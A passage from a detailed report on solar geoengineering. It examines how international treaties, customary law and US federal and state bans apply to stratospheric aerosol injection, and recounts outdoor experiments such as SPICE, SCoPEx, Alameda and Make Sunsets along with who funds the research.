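| Customary duty to prevent harm | None | Risk of significant harm to another state | Duty to stop and repair the damage |

### Weapons, ozone and acid rain

The ENMOD treaty followed the exposure of American cloud seeding over the Ho Chi Minh Trail. SAI fits its definition of environmental modification, and the effects would easily count as widespread and long-lasting, since the negotiators took "long-lasting" to mean a few months. But the convention bans only hostile use and expressly does not restrict peaceful use. A state that foresaw that its SAI would cause a drought abroad would be in breach only if it was using the drought as a weapon. A neighbour that suspected this could complain to the Security Council, where five of the ten states capable of deploying SAI have a veto.

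The Vienna Convention is more promising for an opponent, because it binds every state and does not depend on motive. Its members must take appropriate measures against activities likely to cause harm by modifying the ozone layer. SAI could well qualify, since models suggest that it would delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. The duty is loose, though, and the deployer could reply that it had kept the damage small. The precise limits are in the Montreal Protocol, which applies only to listed chemicals and does not list sulphur dioxide. Members could add it by amendment, as they did in 2016 with hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do almost nothing to ozone. But a deployer could decline to ratify the amendment.

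The air pollution convention began as a response to acid rain, so it directly covers sulphur dioxide. The main treaty only obliges members to "endeavour to limit" pollution, but its Gothenburg Protocol sets national limits on sulphur dioxide for the states that ratified it, including Germany, which emits a few hundred thousand tonnes a year. Cooling the planet by 1°C would take 8 to 16 million tonnes. Injecting that much would put Germany far over its limit if the injections counted, but Germany could argue that they do not, because national totals exclude aircraft emissions at cruising altitude. The compliance committee can recommend changes but cannot impose penalties.

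### Pollution of the sea

Much of the sulphate would eventually fall into the ocean. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, states must control pollution that reaches the sea through the air, but a substance counts as pollution only if it is likely to do harm. A few million tonnes of sulphate spread over all the oceans might not meet that definition.

Opponents could also use the rule that states may not transform one type of pollution into another. In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave an advisory opinion requested by a group of small island states. According to *Governance and Policy*, the tribunal found marine geoengineering incompatible with the convention if it breaks this rule or fails to protect marine life. That finding might matter for marine cloud brightening. The tribunal did not decide whether the rule covers SAI, and applying it there would take a further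 argument, because the injections would add sulphate and leave the carbon dioxide in place rather than turn one into the other.

The convention has the strongest enforcement of any treaty discussed here, since most disputes about marine pollution can go to a court or tribunal without the defendant's separate consent. But the resulting rulings are hard to enforce. In 2016 a tribunal found that China had breached its duty to protect reefs in the South China Sea, and China rejected the ruling.

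The London Protocol bans most dumping at sea, but releasing gas in the stratosphere is hard to describe as dumping. In 2013 its members adopted an amendment that would ban listed ways of placing material in the sea for marine geoengineering, except for approved research. The only method listed so far is ocean fertilisation, adding nutrients such as iron to make plankton absorb more carbon dioxide. Two thirds of the members must ratify the amendment before it takes effect, but more than a decade later only a handful have. It would not apply to SAI even if it took effect.

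Marine cloud brightening is closer to the protocol's subject. In October 2025, the members of the protocol and the older London Convention reaffirmed that it falls under their precautionary approach. They also noted a rise in small trials and revived a working group to look for gaps in the rules. A state that sprayed sea salt from ships would therefore face more developed rules than one that injected sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, although the effects of the spraying would probably be more local.

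### A moratorium in all but law

In October 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted decision X/33 in Nagoya, Japan. Paragraph 8(w) asks governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is "an adequate scientific basis" for it and the risks have been properly considered. The request applies while the world lacks effective controls on geoengineering. It exempts small studies in a controlled setting if they are needed to gather specific data and are thoroughly assessed first. A footnote defines geoengineering to include large-scale reduction of sunlight, which clearly covers SAI.

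The label "de facto moratorium" dates from the day the meeting closed, when the campaign group ETC Group used it in a press release, *Geoengineering Moratorium at UN Ministerial in Japan* (2010). The group also claimed that any public or private experiment would violate the decision. The label is a reasonable description of the politics, since the 193 members agreed by consensus that geoengineering should not happen until certain conditions were met, and those conditions are still unmet. The claim about experiments goes too far because it ignores the exception for research.

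Lawyers who dispute the label point to the opening of paragraph 8, which only "invites" governments to consider the guidance in light of their national circumstances. The convention gives its members' conference no general power to create binding duties, and a state that ignores the invitation faces no consequences. Members have also done little to carry out the guidance. In a later decision, reproduced on the United Nations treaty portal InforMEA, they noted that very few had reported any measures under 8(w). The Convention on Biological Diversity secretariat's page, *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, lists the submissions it received, including those from Britain, France, Canada and Bolivia.

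The decision has gained some weight with repetition. ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024) reports that members reaffirmed it by consensus at their 2024 meeting in Cali and urged one another to implement it. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) accepted that decisions by a treaty's members can sometimes count as agreement on what the treaty means. If 8(w) counted, it would help define the convention's binding duties, such as the duty to assess projects that could damage biodiversity. But 8(w) has a weak claim to count because it only invites members to consider guidance.

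The exception for research was still in dispute at the October 2026 meeting in Yerevan. *Conference Of the Parties #17 of the Convention On Biological Diversity* (Roguski, 2026), a campaigner's account written during the talks, describes African and Pacific island delegations trying to close loopholes while others resisted any language against national research. Roguski admitted that accurate information was very hard to get. A week after the meeting, the campaign coalition HOME Alliance (2026) was still calling on governments to uphold the moratorium, so it evidently thought the decision had survived.

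The decision would probably not make the injections in the example illegal, but the state would then find it very hard to claim that other countries had never objected to the idea.

### The duty not to harm other states

The rule that fits best comes from a dispute over sulphur dioxide fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, which damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State in the 1920s and 1930s. An arbitral tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. Canada paid compensation, and the smelter had to control its emissions.

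International courts have since developed this into a general duty that binds every state, whatever treaties it has joined. A state must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to others, which means taking the precautions a responsible government would take. It must assess the likely effects of a risky project in advance, and notify and consult the countries at risk.

The state in the example consulted nobody, so it would very probably be in breach from the start. An opponent could prove this without showing that the injections had caused a drought, so the case would be much easier to make than a claim for damage. But a government could easily avoid the breach by publishing an assessment and consulting its neighbours in good faith. It could then go ahead over their objections, because the duty to consult does not give them a veto.

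Whether that would be enough depends on how much caution due diligence requires. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) presents an argument by the legal scholar Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors:

1. Precaution is part of due diligence, and it ordinarily restrains an activity until evidence shows that the risks are acceptable.
2. Only a full-scale deployment could provide that evidence for solar geoengineering.
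3. Such a deployment would impose the very risks it was meant to assess.
4. So states must not develop, test outdoors or deploy solar geoengineering.

They reject the conclusion of a May 2026 United Nations Environment Programme working paper that solar geoengineering is not viable at present but that further research under global oversight is prudent.

The precautionary argument is much stronger against deployment than against experiments. Releasing a few kilograms of material creates no serious risk of harm in another country, so it does not trigger the duty to prevent such harm, which precaution is supposed to help interpret. A ban on small tests needs another justification, such as the claim that they build momentum towards deployment.

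Supporters of SAI can also appeal to precaution. Under the 1992 UN climate convention, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. It is debatable whether cooling the planet is such a measure. *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (January'2026)* (Geoengineering News, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has announced US withdrawal from the convention. The provision may therefore soon no longer apply to the United States, though the customary duty still would.

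A state that breached the duty would have to end the breach and repair the damage. Stopping at once could cause a termination shock, so a court might have to settle for a slow phase-out. The court would also need jurisdiction. Only five of the ten capable states (Britain, Germany, Japan, Canada and India) accept the general jurisdiction of the ICJ, all with reservations. India's reservations exclude claims by past or present members of the Commonwealth, including Pakistan and Bangladesh, two of the neighbours most likely to complain about a changed monsoon. France withdrew its acceptance in 1974, while Australia and New Zealand were suing it over nuclear tests.

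### Liability and compensation

A state that exercised due diligence could still cause a drought, and it might owe nothing. Strict liability would close this gap by making the operator pay even if it had not been careless. States already accept strict liability for satellites. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million under the rules on space objects, and the Soviet Union paid half. A claimant would still have to prove causation, which was simple for Canada because searchers could pick up pieces of the satellite, but would be very hard for a country whose monsoon had failed.

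Joshua Horton and David Keith proposed a way to avoid having to prove that stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) caused a particular harm in a 2019 paper, *Multilateral parametric climate risk insurance*. States that wanted SAI would back parametric insurance for states that feared it. Parametric policies pay out at an agreed level of rainfall or wind, whatever the cause. Countries in the Caribbean and Africa already use them for storms and drought.

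Suppose a policy pays $1 billion for a drought that strikes in 5% of years, at an average cost of $50 million a year. A deployer that expects stratospheric aerosol injection to lower the chance to 4% would expect to pay $40 million a year. An opponent that expects the chance to rise to 10% would value the same cover at $100 million a year. Their disagreement about the science could therefore make the policy attractive to both governments. Offering it would also show that the deployer believed its forecasts. The scheme does little about a government that ignores its neighbours, because nobody could make that government offer the insurance.

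It is also debatable whether the deployer should pay. A hot, poor country that used SAI to prevent mass deaths could argue that the large emitters had forced it to act. The ICJ's 2025 opinion would support this argument, because the court held that states can owe reparation for climate damage when they breach their duties on emissions. If sued over lost rainfall, the deployer might bring a counterclaim, and both sides would then have to prove causation.

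### American law

The only US federal law specifically about changing the weather, the Weather Modification Reporting Act of 1972, mainly requires operators to report their activities to NOAA, which cannot approve or prohibit them. Hester and Segall (2026) report in *The Case Against Blanket Bans* that this reporting system works badly. In February 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that 78% of initial reports contained at least one error. It also found that the forms were not designed for solar geoengineering.

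The Clean Air Act may provide a stronger basis for regulating solar geoengineering, because it requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate activities that the agency reasonably expects to endanger health or welfare by affecting the stratosphere. The EPA said in July 2025 that it was reviewing its powers, and it demanded information from at least one start-up that had released sulphur dioxide. By mid-2026 it had issued no rules on solar geoengineering.

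State legislatures have gone much further:

- **Tennessee** passed the first ban in April 2024. It prohibits releasing chemicals "within the borders of this state" for the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather or sunlight. Serrano, in *States Are Moving to Ban Weather Modification, Enshrining Conspiracy Into Law*, notes that the text claims it is "documented" that the federal government may conduct such experiments.
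- **Florida** followed in June 2025 with a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Public airports must report every month on aircraft equipped to modify the weather, and lose state funding if they fail to, according to Florida Politics.
- **Louisiana** passed its ban the same month, and it took effect that August.

No other state had enacted a ban by 27 July 2026, the date of SRM360's *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* (2026). SRM360 counts 37 states where legislators have proposed one since 2023, while Hester and Segall count 133 bills in 38 states. Many of the bills would also affect cloud seeding, and five of the states with proposed or enacted bans have active cloud-seeding programmes. To avoid this, a Wyoming bill included an exemption for cloud-seeding agents (Wyoming Legislature 2026). No violations have been found under Florida's law. Hester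 and Segall would prefer a permit system that let states attach conditions to small experiments and prohibit large releases that lacked approval.

Three federal bills take different approaches to geoengineering and weather modification. The Clear Skies Act, which Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene introduced in 2025 to criminalise weather modification, did not become law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research*. Representative Eli Crane's Atmospheric Study Act of January 2026 had no co-sponsors and would only order a report on the possible harms of geoengineering. The broadest bill, H.R. 7452, the Air Quality Act, which Representative Greg Steube introduced on 9 February 2026, would make each release a separate crime, with up to five years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Fleetwood's *Federal Bill Would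 Ban Geoengineering, Aerosol Injection, and Weather Modification Nationwide* reports that it went to three House committees. Each bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

The state bans could stop a company from operating in Florida or Louisiana. The 30th parallel, a favoured latitude for injection in recent simulations, crosses both states, but the company could move to Texas or fly over the Gulf of Mexico. The bans would be much less effective against the federal government, since the Constitution generally prevents states from regulating federal operations. Federal facilities do have to obey state air pollution rules under the Clean Air Act, so a state might argue that its ban is one. However, the president can exempt a facility when the national interest is paramount.

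H.R. 7452 would also apply to federal officials, because it covers public entities and their employees. But the Justice Department would have to prosecute people for carrying out the president's own programme, and the president could pardon them. A ban passed by Congress would therefore work better by limiting money and legal authority than by threatening prison.

None of these laws would stop a foreign government. H.R. 7452 applies to weather modification "in the United States", and a state ban ends at the state's border. Similarly, Mexico, which announced a ban on experiments in 2023, could close its airspace to the aircraft but could not keep out aerosol drifting in from elsewhere.

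## Outdoor experiments, cancelled and unauthorised

Few people have tried to test solar geoengineering outdoors, and three of the best-known projects, all run by universities, ended early. An American start-up claimed to have released two small balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking anyone's permission. Mexico afterwards announced a ban on such experiments, but the start-up is still in business.

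| Test | Planned or actual release | Who agreed to it beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE, England, 2011–2012 | About two bathtubs of water | A public research council, which then postponed it | The team cancelled it |
| SCoPEx equipment flight, Sweden, 2021 | Nothing | The launch company; the advisory committee was still reviewing it | Harvard and the launch company called it off |
| SCoPEx, later flights | Up to 2 kg of calcium carbonate | Nobody yet | Harvard closed the project in 2024 |
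| Alameda, California, 2024 | Sea-salt mist, for about 20 minutes | The museum that hosted it, but not the city | The city stopped it |
| Make Sunsets, Mexico, 2022 | Under 20 g of sulphur dioxide | Nobody | Mexico announced a ban afterwards |
| Andrew Lockley, England, 2022 | About 400 g of sulphur dioxide | His commercial partner | He completed it |
| Make Sunsets, United States, since 2023 | More than 140 kg of sulphur dioxide | Nobody | No authority has stopped it |

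### SPICE and the patent

The Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering project (SPICE) was a three-year British study that cost £1.6 million. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* lists three goals: to find particles other than sulphate that reflect sunlight well, to test a way to deliver them, and to model their effects. Only the delivery system needed an outdoor test. According to the University of Cambridge's *SPICE Project announced at British Science Festival*, engineers planned to hang a hose from a helium balloon 1 km up, pump water through it, and study how the hose and balloon behaved in different weather. A working system would have had to reach 20 km.

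The test was about as dangerous as flying any other tethered balloon. A panel convened by the funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, was largely satisfied about safety but wanted the team to do more to explain the test, consider how others might later use the technology, and find out what the public thought. Sensors and Systems' *Climate Fix Tech Test Put On Hold* (2011) reported that the test was then delayed for six months while the scientists talked to their critics. ETC Group was campaigning against the test as a first step towards deployment.

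A conflict of interest then emerged. Two people involved in SPICE had applied for a patent on the delivery system before anyone proposed the project, and the rest of the team learned the details only a year after the project began. The project's leader, Matt Watson of Bristol University, said in The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate change project* that this had caused many members, including him, "significant discomfort". He added that the applicants were trying to make clear that they wanted to protect the idea, not profit from it.

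The team cancelled the test in May 2012. Watson cited the patent and the lack of an international agreement on how to govern such research. Chestney, reporting for Reuters, quoted him saying that all the partners had agreed to the decision. Watson also thought that further delay would amount to cancellation, because the results would become less valuable over time. The laboratory work and modelling continued.

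The SPICE researchers cancelled the test themselves and had a good reason, so it is a poor example of protesters stopping harmless science. The campaign against it probably contributed to the delay, which made the test less useful.

### SCoPEx and the flight from Kiruna

The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), led by Frank Keutsch and David Keith at Harvard, came closer to testing SAI itself. The plan was for a balloon with propellers to release between 100 g and 2 kg of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, about 20 km up. The balloon would then fly back through the plume to measure how the particles spread, scattered light and altered the surrounding air. According to Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, foundations and philanthropists provided most of the money.

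No regulator had a procedure for approving an experiment like this, so Harvard created its own. *Harvard geoengineering project abandoned*, by Frumkin and Peng, reports that the university appointed an outside advisory committee in 2019. The researchers promised not to fly without the committee's formal recommendation.

The Keutsch Group, which ran the project, planned the first flight for June 2021 from Esrange, a space centre near Kiruna in northern Sweden. It wanted to check that the winch, propellers, power supply, navigation and communications worked. The balloon would have carried no equipment for releasing anything, and the flight would have posed the same physical risk as that of an ordinary scientific balloon.

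That February, opponents wrote to three Swedish ministers. The letter, which campaigners posted as Geoengineering Monitor's *Letter to the Swedish Government on Planned SCoPEx Test Flight* (2021), stressed that the launch company, the Swedish Space Corporation, was state-owned. The Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of northern Europe, and Swedish environmental groups wrote to the advisory committee. Their *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* demanded that Harvard cancel the flight because the technology it would help develop carried risks of catastrophe. The signatories also complained that the team had arranged the launch without talking to the Swedish authorities, the Saami or the wider public.

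At the end of March, the launch company and Harvard jointly called off the flight, according to the Saami Council's *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard*. The committee recommended that the team consult people in Sweden before trying again. The Council then campaigned to shut down the whole project, arguing that there was no acceptable reason to run it in Sweden or anywhere else.

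The project formally continued for almost three more years. In late 2023 the researchers said they intended to suspend it, and the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) ended its work on 18 March 2024, the day Harvard announced the closure. The letter clearly helped to stop the Swedish flight, but it is less clear what ended the project. Keith had moved to the University of Chicago in 2023, and the team had not flown the balloon anywhere else. SCoPEx had to design its own rules while trying to follow them, and *Do small outdoor geoengineering experiments require governance?* (2024), an article in *Science*, draws the lesson that research needs standard rules set in advance.

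### Alameda

In spring 2024, University of Washington researchers tested equipment for marine cloud brightening in Alameda, on San Francisco Bay. They set up a machine resembling a snow-maker on the flight deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum, and sprayed a fine mist of sea salt along the deck to measure how the particles spread. The researchers told CBS News that the amounts were very small and that the spray was not designed to alter clouds or the weather. According to Urban@UW's *Cloud brightening study in California is halted by local officials*, however, versions of the machine could eventually do so.

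The team had the museum's consent but had not told the museum's landlord, the city. Officials found out about the spraying from news stories in early April and ordered it to stop because it broke the lease, according to the City of Alameda's *City responds to questions*.

The city then hired consultants, who found "little to no risk" to residents or wildlife, as the Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment* reports. City staff recommended letting the work resume, perhaps with air monitors. Early on 5 June, all five council members voted to refuse. The City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* gives their reasons. Nobody had notified the city or the public, and the researchers had not contacted the regional air and water regulators. The council also wanted more analysis of health effects and worried about spraying so close to the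 public, especially young people.

The campaigners Hughes and Rangani (2024), in *City of Alameda puts a stop*, likewise emphasised the lack of public notice or council review. Sarah Doherty, who directed the university's programme, told the council that working only through the museum had been "an error" and apologised, according to *California city votes to block solar geoengineering experiment* (2024). The machine had run for about 20 minutes.

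### Balloons over Baja California

Make Sunsets, the company Luke Iseman founded with Andrew Song, took almost none of these steps. Iseman says he launched two balloons from Mexico's Baja California peninsula in 2022, each carrying less than 10 g of sulphur dioxide. He told The Verge that the company had bought its sulphur and balloons on Amazon and had not tracked the flights, so it did not know whether the gas reached the stratosphere. The number of balloons is also uncertain. Gizmodo noted that Iseman later spoke of one balloon, and that a company blog post referred to its activities in Mexico "if any".

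*A startup says it's begun releasing particles into the atmosphere* (MIT Technology Review, December 2022) made the launches public. Some scientists who had long studied SAI were deeply troubled that the company had acted without public engagement or scientific scrutiny. The company was already selling "cooling credits" for future flights.

Mexico responded within three weeks. On 13 January, the environment ministry and the national science council announced that they would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments and stop any under way, according to Conacyt's *La experimentación con geoingeniería solar no será permitida en México* (2023). They cited the precautionary principle and the moratorium under the Convention on Biological Diversity. ETC Group's *Mexico sets a global precautionary example by stopping solar geoengineering experiments* (2023) reports that the company had neither permits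 nor a licence to do business in Mexico, and had not obtained the consent of Indigenous peoples in the area. In The Jakarta Post's *How two weather balloons led Mexico to ban solar geoengineering* (2023), Agustín Ávila, an environment ministry official, asked why an American company was experimenting in Mexico and not at home.

A second government statement in April, Conacyt's *México antepone el principio precautorio y la justicia climática* (2023), presented the ban as a defence of Mexican sovereignty. The government had still given no further details of the ban two years later, according to SRM360's *US Environmental Protection Agency Shines Spotlight on “Make Sunsets”*. Even so, the announcement led Make Sunsets to move to the United States.

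### What a cooling credit buys

The company resumed launches in Nevada and California in February 2023. SRM360's *Make Sunsets* counts more than 160 balloons and 140 kg of sulphur dioxide since then. The company claimed more than 200 balloons and 200,000 credits by November 2025, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the stratosphere*.

Each credit pays for one gram of sulphur dioxide. Scientific American's *It's Time to Engineer the Sky* gives the price as $10. The founders say that a gram offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year, but this looks several times too generous. It would take 3.6 to 7.2 g a year by the IPCC's and the Royal Society's estimates. Small doses work better per gram, which might narrow the gap, but a buyer who wanted to cancel a tonne of emissions would still have to keep buying credits for centuries.

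At $10 a gram, the credits price a tonne of sulphur dioxide at $10 million, compared with a few thousand dollars in published estimates for a fleet of aircraft. Buying them is more like donating to a cause than buying cooling. SRM360 calls the credits unverified and notes that the European Commission has received recommendations to block their sale.

### The EPA's inquiry

On 15 April 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from Make Sunsets under the Clean Air Act. Its letter, EPA (2025), gave the founders 30 days to answer questions meant to establish whether the act applied to them. In its announcement, the agency claimed that Mexico had already banned the company. Mexico had not banned it by name, and the agency later corrected the mistake, according to Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*.

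The legal case was weak. Tracy Hester, an environmental lawyer at the University of Houston, told SRM360 that the act did not squarely apply and offered no clear way to regulate the launches. Iseman argued that the relevant threshold for sulphur dioxide was 100 tons a year, while his largest balloon had carried 3.1 kg. In July, EPA's *Government Action* described the company's total of about 0.1 tons as "extraordinarily low", but said the agency was still looking for powers to halt the launches, especially if they grew.

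The EPA has apparently not found any legal powers it wishes to use. In The Lion's *‘Terrible idea’*, its head, Lee Zeldin, said a larger release would be a clearer case of a possible violation, and that the one entity actually releasing anything was "doing almost none of it". In December 2026, Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* found no public record of a federal order to stop.

Money may be a tighter limit. Make Sunsets took in $10,328 that November and spent $24,904. It reported $527,318 in cash and expected it to last 13 months. The cash would last 21 months at November's rate of spending even with no income, so the company evidently plans to spend faster.

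### Lockley's flight

Andrew Lockley's project attracted much less official attention. In September 2022, Lockley, an independent researcher working with the company European Astrotech, launched a balloon from Buckinghamshire, in southeast England. It burst about 24 km up and released around 400 g of sulphur dioxide. MIT Technology Review reported that this may have been the first verified release of a measured amount of gas in the stratosphere for geoengineering. An earlier flight in October 2021 probably released a trace of gas, but its instruments had a problem and the team never recovered the system.

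Lockley called the project Stratospheric Aerosol Transport and Nucleation, or SATAN. He told an online discussion group, in *SATAN pre print*, that it was a flight test of a craft for small experiments. He thought helium supplies, falling debris and flight tracking remained major obstacles to using balloons on a large scale. Other researchers have questioned whether the flight had any scientific or engineering merit.

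The public learned about the test flight only the following March. The economist Gernot Wagner told Temple, in *Researchers launched a solar geoengineering test flight in the UK last fall*, that it was an "innocuous experiment", at least in its direct effects. The usual objections concerned where such tests might lead. Lockley (2023) replied in the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps* with *Geoengineering experiments are essential*, whose full title adds that such experiments must be regulated.

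### Compared with a flight or a power station

Iseman estimates that an airliner emits more than 6 kg of sulphur dioxide on a flight between San Francisco and New York. The Mexican balloons would have released less than a three-hundredth of that, and Lockley's about a fifteenth. The 140 kg from all of Make Sunsets' American launches is about as much as 23 such flights emit. The climate scientist Daniele Visioni told SRM360 that some American coal plants emit over 20 tons of sulphate a day, and at that rate a plant would emit 140 kg in about ten minutes.

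Sulphur dioxide cools far more per gram in the stratosphere than near the ground, so comparing weights alone somewhat understates the effect of the 140 kg. Even if it cooled 50 times as much, 140 kg would be equivalent to only 7 tonnes at ground level, less than half a day's emissions from one such plant. By the Royal Society's estimates, releasing all 140 kg in one year would cool the planet by about a hundred-millionth of a degree.

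### Whether trivial risks stopped the tests

Supporters of research can fairly say that nobody showed that any of the three university projects posed a serious physical danger. SPICE would have sprayed water, the Kiruna balloon would have released nothing, and the consultants in Alameda found almost no risk. If only physical harm matters, stopping these tests was unreasonable.

Abandoning SPICE's test was probably a small loss, because a hose 20 km high is no longer a leading option for delivering aerosols. The loss of SCoPEx was greater, because the behaviour of particles in a fresh plume affects how much material a given amount of cooling would take, and researchers cannot determine this from models alone.

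The opponents of SPICE and SCoPEx mostly objected to the purpose of the tests rather than their physical danger, so no safety assessment could have answered them. In 2011, the year SPICE was due to fly, researchers released smoke from a ship off California to see how it changed low clouds. The experiment, E-PEACE, put more material into the air than SPICE would have, but it met very little opposition, probably because most people saw it as cloud physics.

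### Consent and the next step

The objection about consent is strongest in Alameda. The researchers released a substance on city property, near people who had not heard about it, and later admitted that they should have asked. The council was entitled to decide whether they could resume, though it might have been overcautious in refusing.

At Kiruna the argument is harder to make. People nearby had no more reason to fear this balloon than any other from Esrange. They objected to SAI itself, which would affect everyone. If that gives people a veto over a test, everyone on Earth has one and no test could go ahead. A more modest version avoids this problem. Researchers who choose a launch site owe the people living there an explanation and a hearing before they book the flight, and the Harvard team had provided neither in Sweden.

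Opponents who fear that small tests build momentum towards deployment can point to some evidence of larger plans. Reuters described SPICE's 1 km hose as preparation for gradually scaling up to a possible 20 km system. In July 2025, E&E News reported on documents showing that the Alameda test's scientists and backers had discussed a later experiment over an area of ocean larger than Puerto Rico. Patents such as the SPICE one could also build momentum, because their owners may profit if governments adopt the technology.

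Plans alone do not show momentum towards deployment, however. After Make Sunsets released sulphur dioxide, Mexico announced a ban and American state legislators began proposing their own. SPICE was cancelled, but a government agency in Britain now funds small outdoor trials. There are too few cases to tell whether experiments make deployment more likely. The worry about momentum is a reason to review each larger step separately, but a weak reason to forbid a balloon flight that releases no material.

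### Who gets stopped

Researchers sometimes complain that those who ask permission face the most scrutiny. Their best example is SCoPEx, which had an advisory committee for almost five years and never released any material. In contrast, Make Sunsets launched over 160 balloons, and Lockley finished his flights before most people had heard of them.

Alameda does not fit this pattern, because the city stopped the test after the researchers had failed to ask permission. Projects with permission are not always cancelled, either. Australian researchers have been testing cloud brightening over the Great Barrier Reef since 2016, mostly with government money, and Poulin reports that the project was still going in late 2025 despite criticism. Make Sunsets has also faced plenty of scrutiny but has been harder to stop.

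A university project depends on a funder, an employer, a launch company and often a landlord, and any of them can withdraw. Make Sunsets needs only balloons, gas and customers, and Iseman told Inside Climate News that its main office was a motorhome. The usual controls therefore work best on university researchers, who are the most likely to publish their results and listen to objections.

This gives researchers a bad incentive to keep quiet, though doing so ended badly in Alameda. Unauthorised releases also make work harder for other researchers. A team working mainly in Argentina studied press coverage of the Mexican launches and told SRM360 that people saw the company as undermining trust in genuine research. The ban Mexico announced would apply to a careful university as well as to another start-up.

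In March 2024 the environmental lawyer David Bookbinder and others petitioned NOAA to extend its reporting rules to the sale of cooling credits and to releases by Americans abroad. A year later he had heard of no result. He told Inside Climate News that he was worried about somebody putting tons of material into the stratosphere with no rules to prevent it, not about Make Sunsets. The pressures that ended the university tests would have little effect on a government that funded its own programme and flew from its own airfields.

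## Who pays for research and what rules it follows

The research council could postpone the SPICE balloon test because it funded the project. No international body has similar power over solar geoengineering research, so the rules a project follows depend largely on who funds it.

Solar geoengineering research still receives little money. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a July 2026 briefing from the UK Parliament's science office, puts worldwide funding from 2007 to 2025 at about $340 million, or about $18 million a year. Half of the total was public. Funding has grown, however, and companies and philanthropists provided over $60 million in 2025 alone. The table lists some of the main sources, which overlap a little because Bill Gates also gave money to Harvard.

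| Source | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Gates's research fund | At least $4.5 million | 2007–2010 |
| Harvard's Solar Geoengineering Research Program | More than $7 million at launch | 2017 |
| Simons Foundation | $50 million planned | Five years from 2024 |
| Quadrature Climate Foundation | $40 million planned | Three years from 2024 |
| UK Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) | About £10 million | From 2025 |
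| UK Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | £56.8 million | From 2025 |
| Investors in Stardust Solutions | $75 million | 2023–2025 |

### Gates, Harvard and the foundations

Bill Gates began funding geoengineering research with his own money in 2007, and the climate scientists David Keith and Ken Caldeira helped him decide where the money went. Critics objected that the same few people were advising a billionaire, distributing his grants and arguing in public for more research. Gates had also invested in Intellectual Ventures, a company that designed a hose for spraying sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. Defenders replied that governments were funding almost nothing, so refusing private money would have meant doing hardly any research. Keith also opposed patents on the core technology. His position addresses the suspicion of profiteering fairly well, but a donor who wants no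 profit still influences which questions researchers study.

Harvard's programme published its funders' names. To keep out donors with the most obvious conflict of interest, it refused money from people or companies that owed most of their wealth to fossil fuels, unless they had a strong record of supporting climate action.

Quadrature shows why such a rule is hard to apply. Its money comes from a hedge fund that has held shares in fossil fuel companies, and in Hartzmark and Shue's model the prospect of SAI raises the value of those shares. The foundation responds that it is a separate charity and mostly funds other climate work. Any hedge fund's gain from this is probably too small and uncertain to explain the grants, but a fund could remove the suspicion of a financial motive by selling the shares.

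Some newer organisations exist to speed up the research. Reflective (2026) says it aims to "radically accelerate" work on reflecting sunlight. In 2025 it paid for eight studies of injection at high latitudes and low altitudes, which modified versions of existing jets could carry out. It has since published a database that ranks the technical unknowns by how uncertain they are, how much they matter to decisions and how easily research could resolve them. Its research roadmap calls for outdoor releases of gradually increasing size. According to an MIT Technology Review article translated by the campaign site NoGeoingegneria in *SEMPRE PIÙ UFFICIALE*, Reflective expects the plan to cost about $370 million over ten years if funders coordinate, and nearly $1.4 billion over twenty if they don't. Even the lower figure is more than the world spent on the subject from 2007 to 2025.

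An organisation founded to accelerate research may find it hard to conclude that the research should slow down. Reflective responds that it does not advocate deployment, and its public rankings do let outsiders challenge its priorities. But the first version of the database leaves out questions about governance and geopolitics, which many critics consider the most important.

Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, organised a summit in Reykjavik in October 2026 that drew more than 250 people. Its chief scientist, Joshua Elliott, told Heatmap (*Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026) that the world had "blown past every possible reasonable threshold" for the existing approach to climate change to work. Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026) lists a report the organisation published that summer on "permission space" and "narrative framing" for what it calls climate stabilisation.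 A funder that works to make a technology acceptable to the public while also paying for research into its safety has a conflict of interest, even if it does not profit from the technology.

The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), an American non-profit that works on governance, left Reykjavik uneasy. In its *Big ambitions, bigger questions*, Whitney Peterson and Shuchi Talati describe new participants with large financial and technical interests, some of whom are pressing to move faster with fewer constraints.

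### Public money in Britain

ARIA, an independent agency that the British government set up to fund risky research, is now the largest public funder in the field. At recent exchange rates, its £56.8 million programme is worth about as much as Stardust has raised. ARIA announced 21 projects in May 2025, and by that December there were 22, according to *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025). Five include outdoor experiments.

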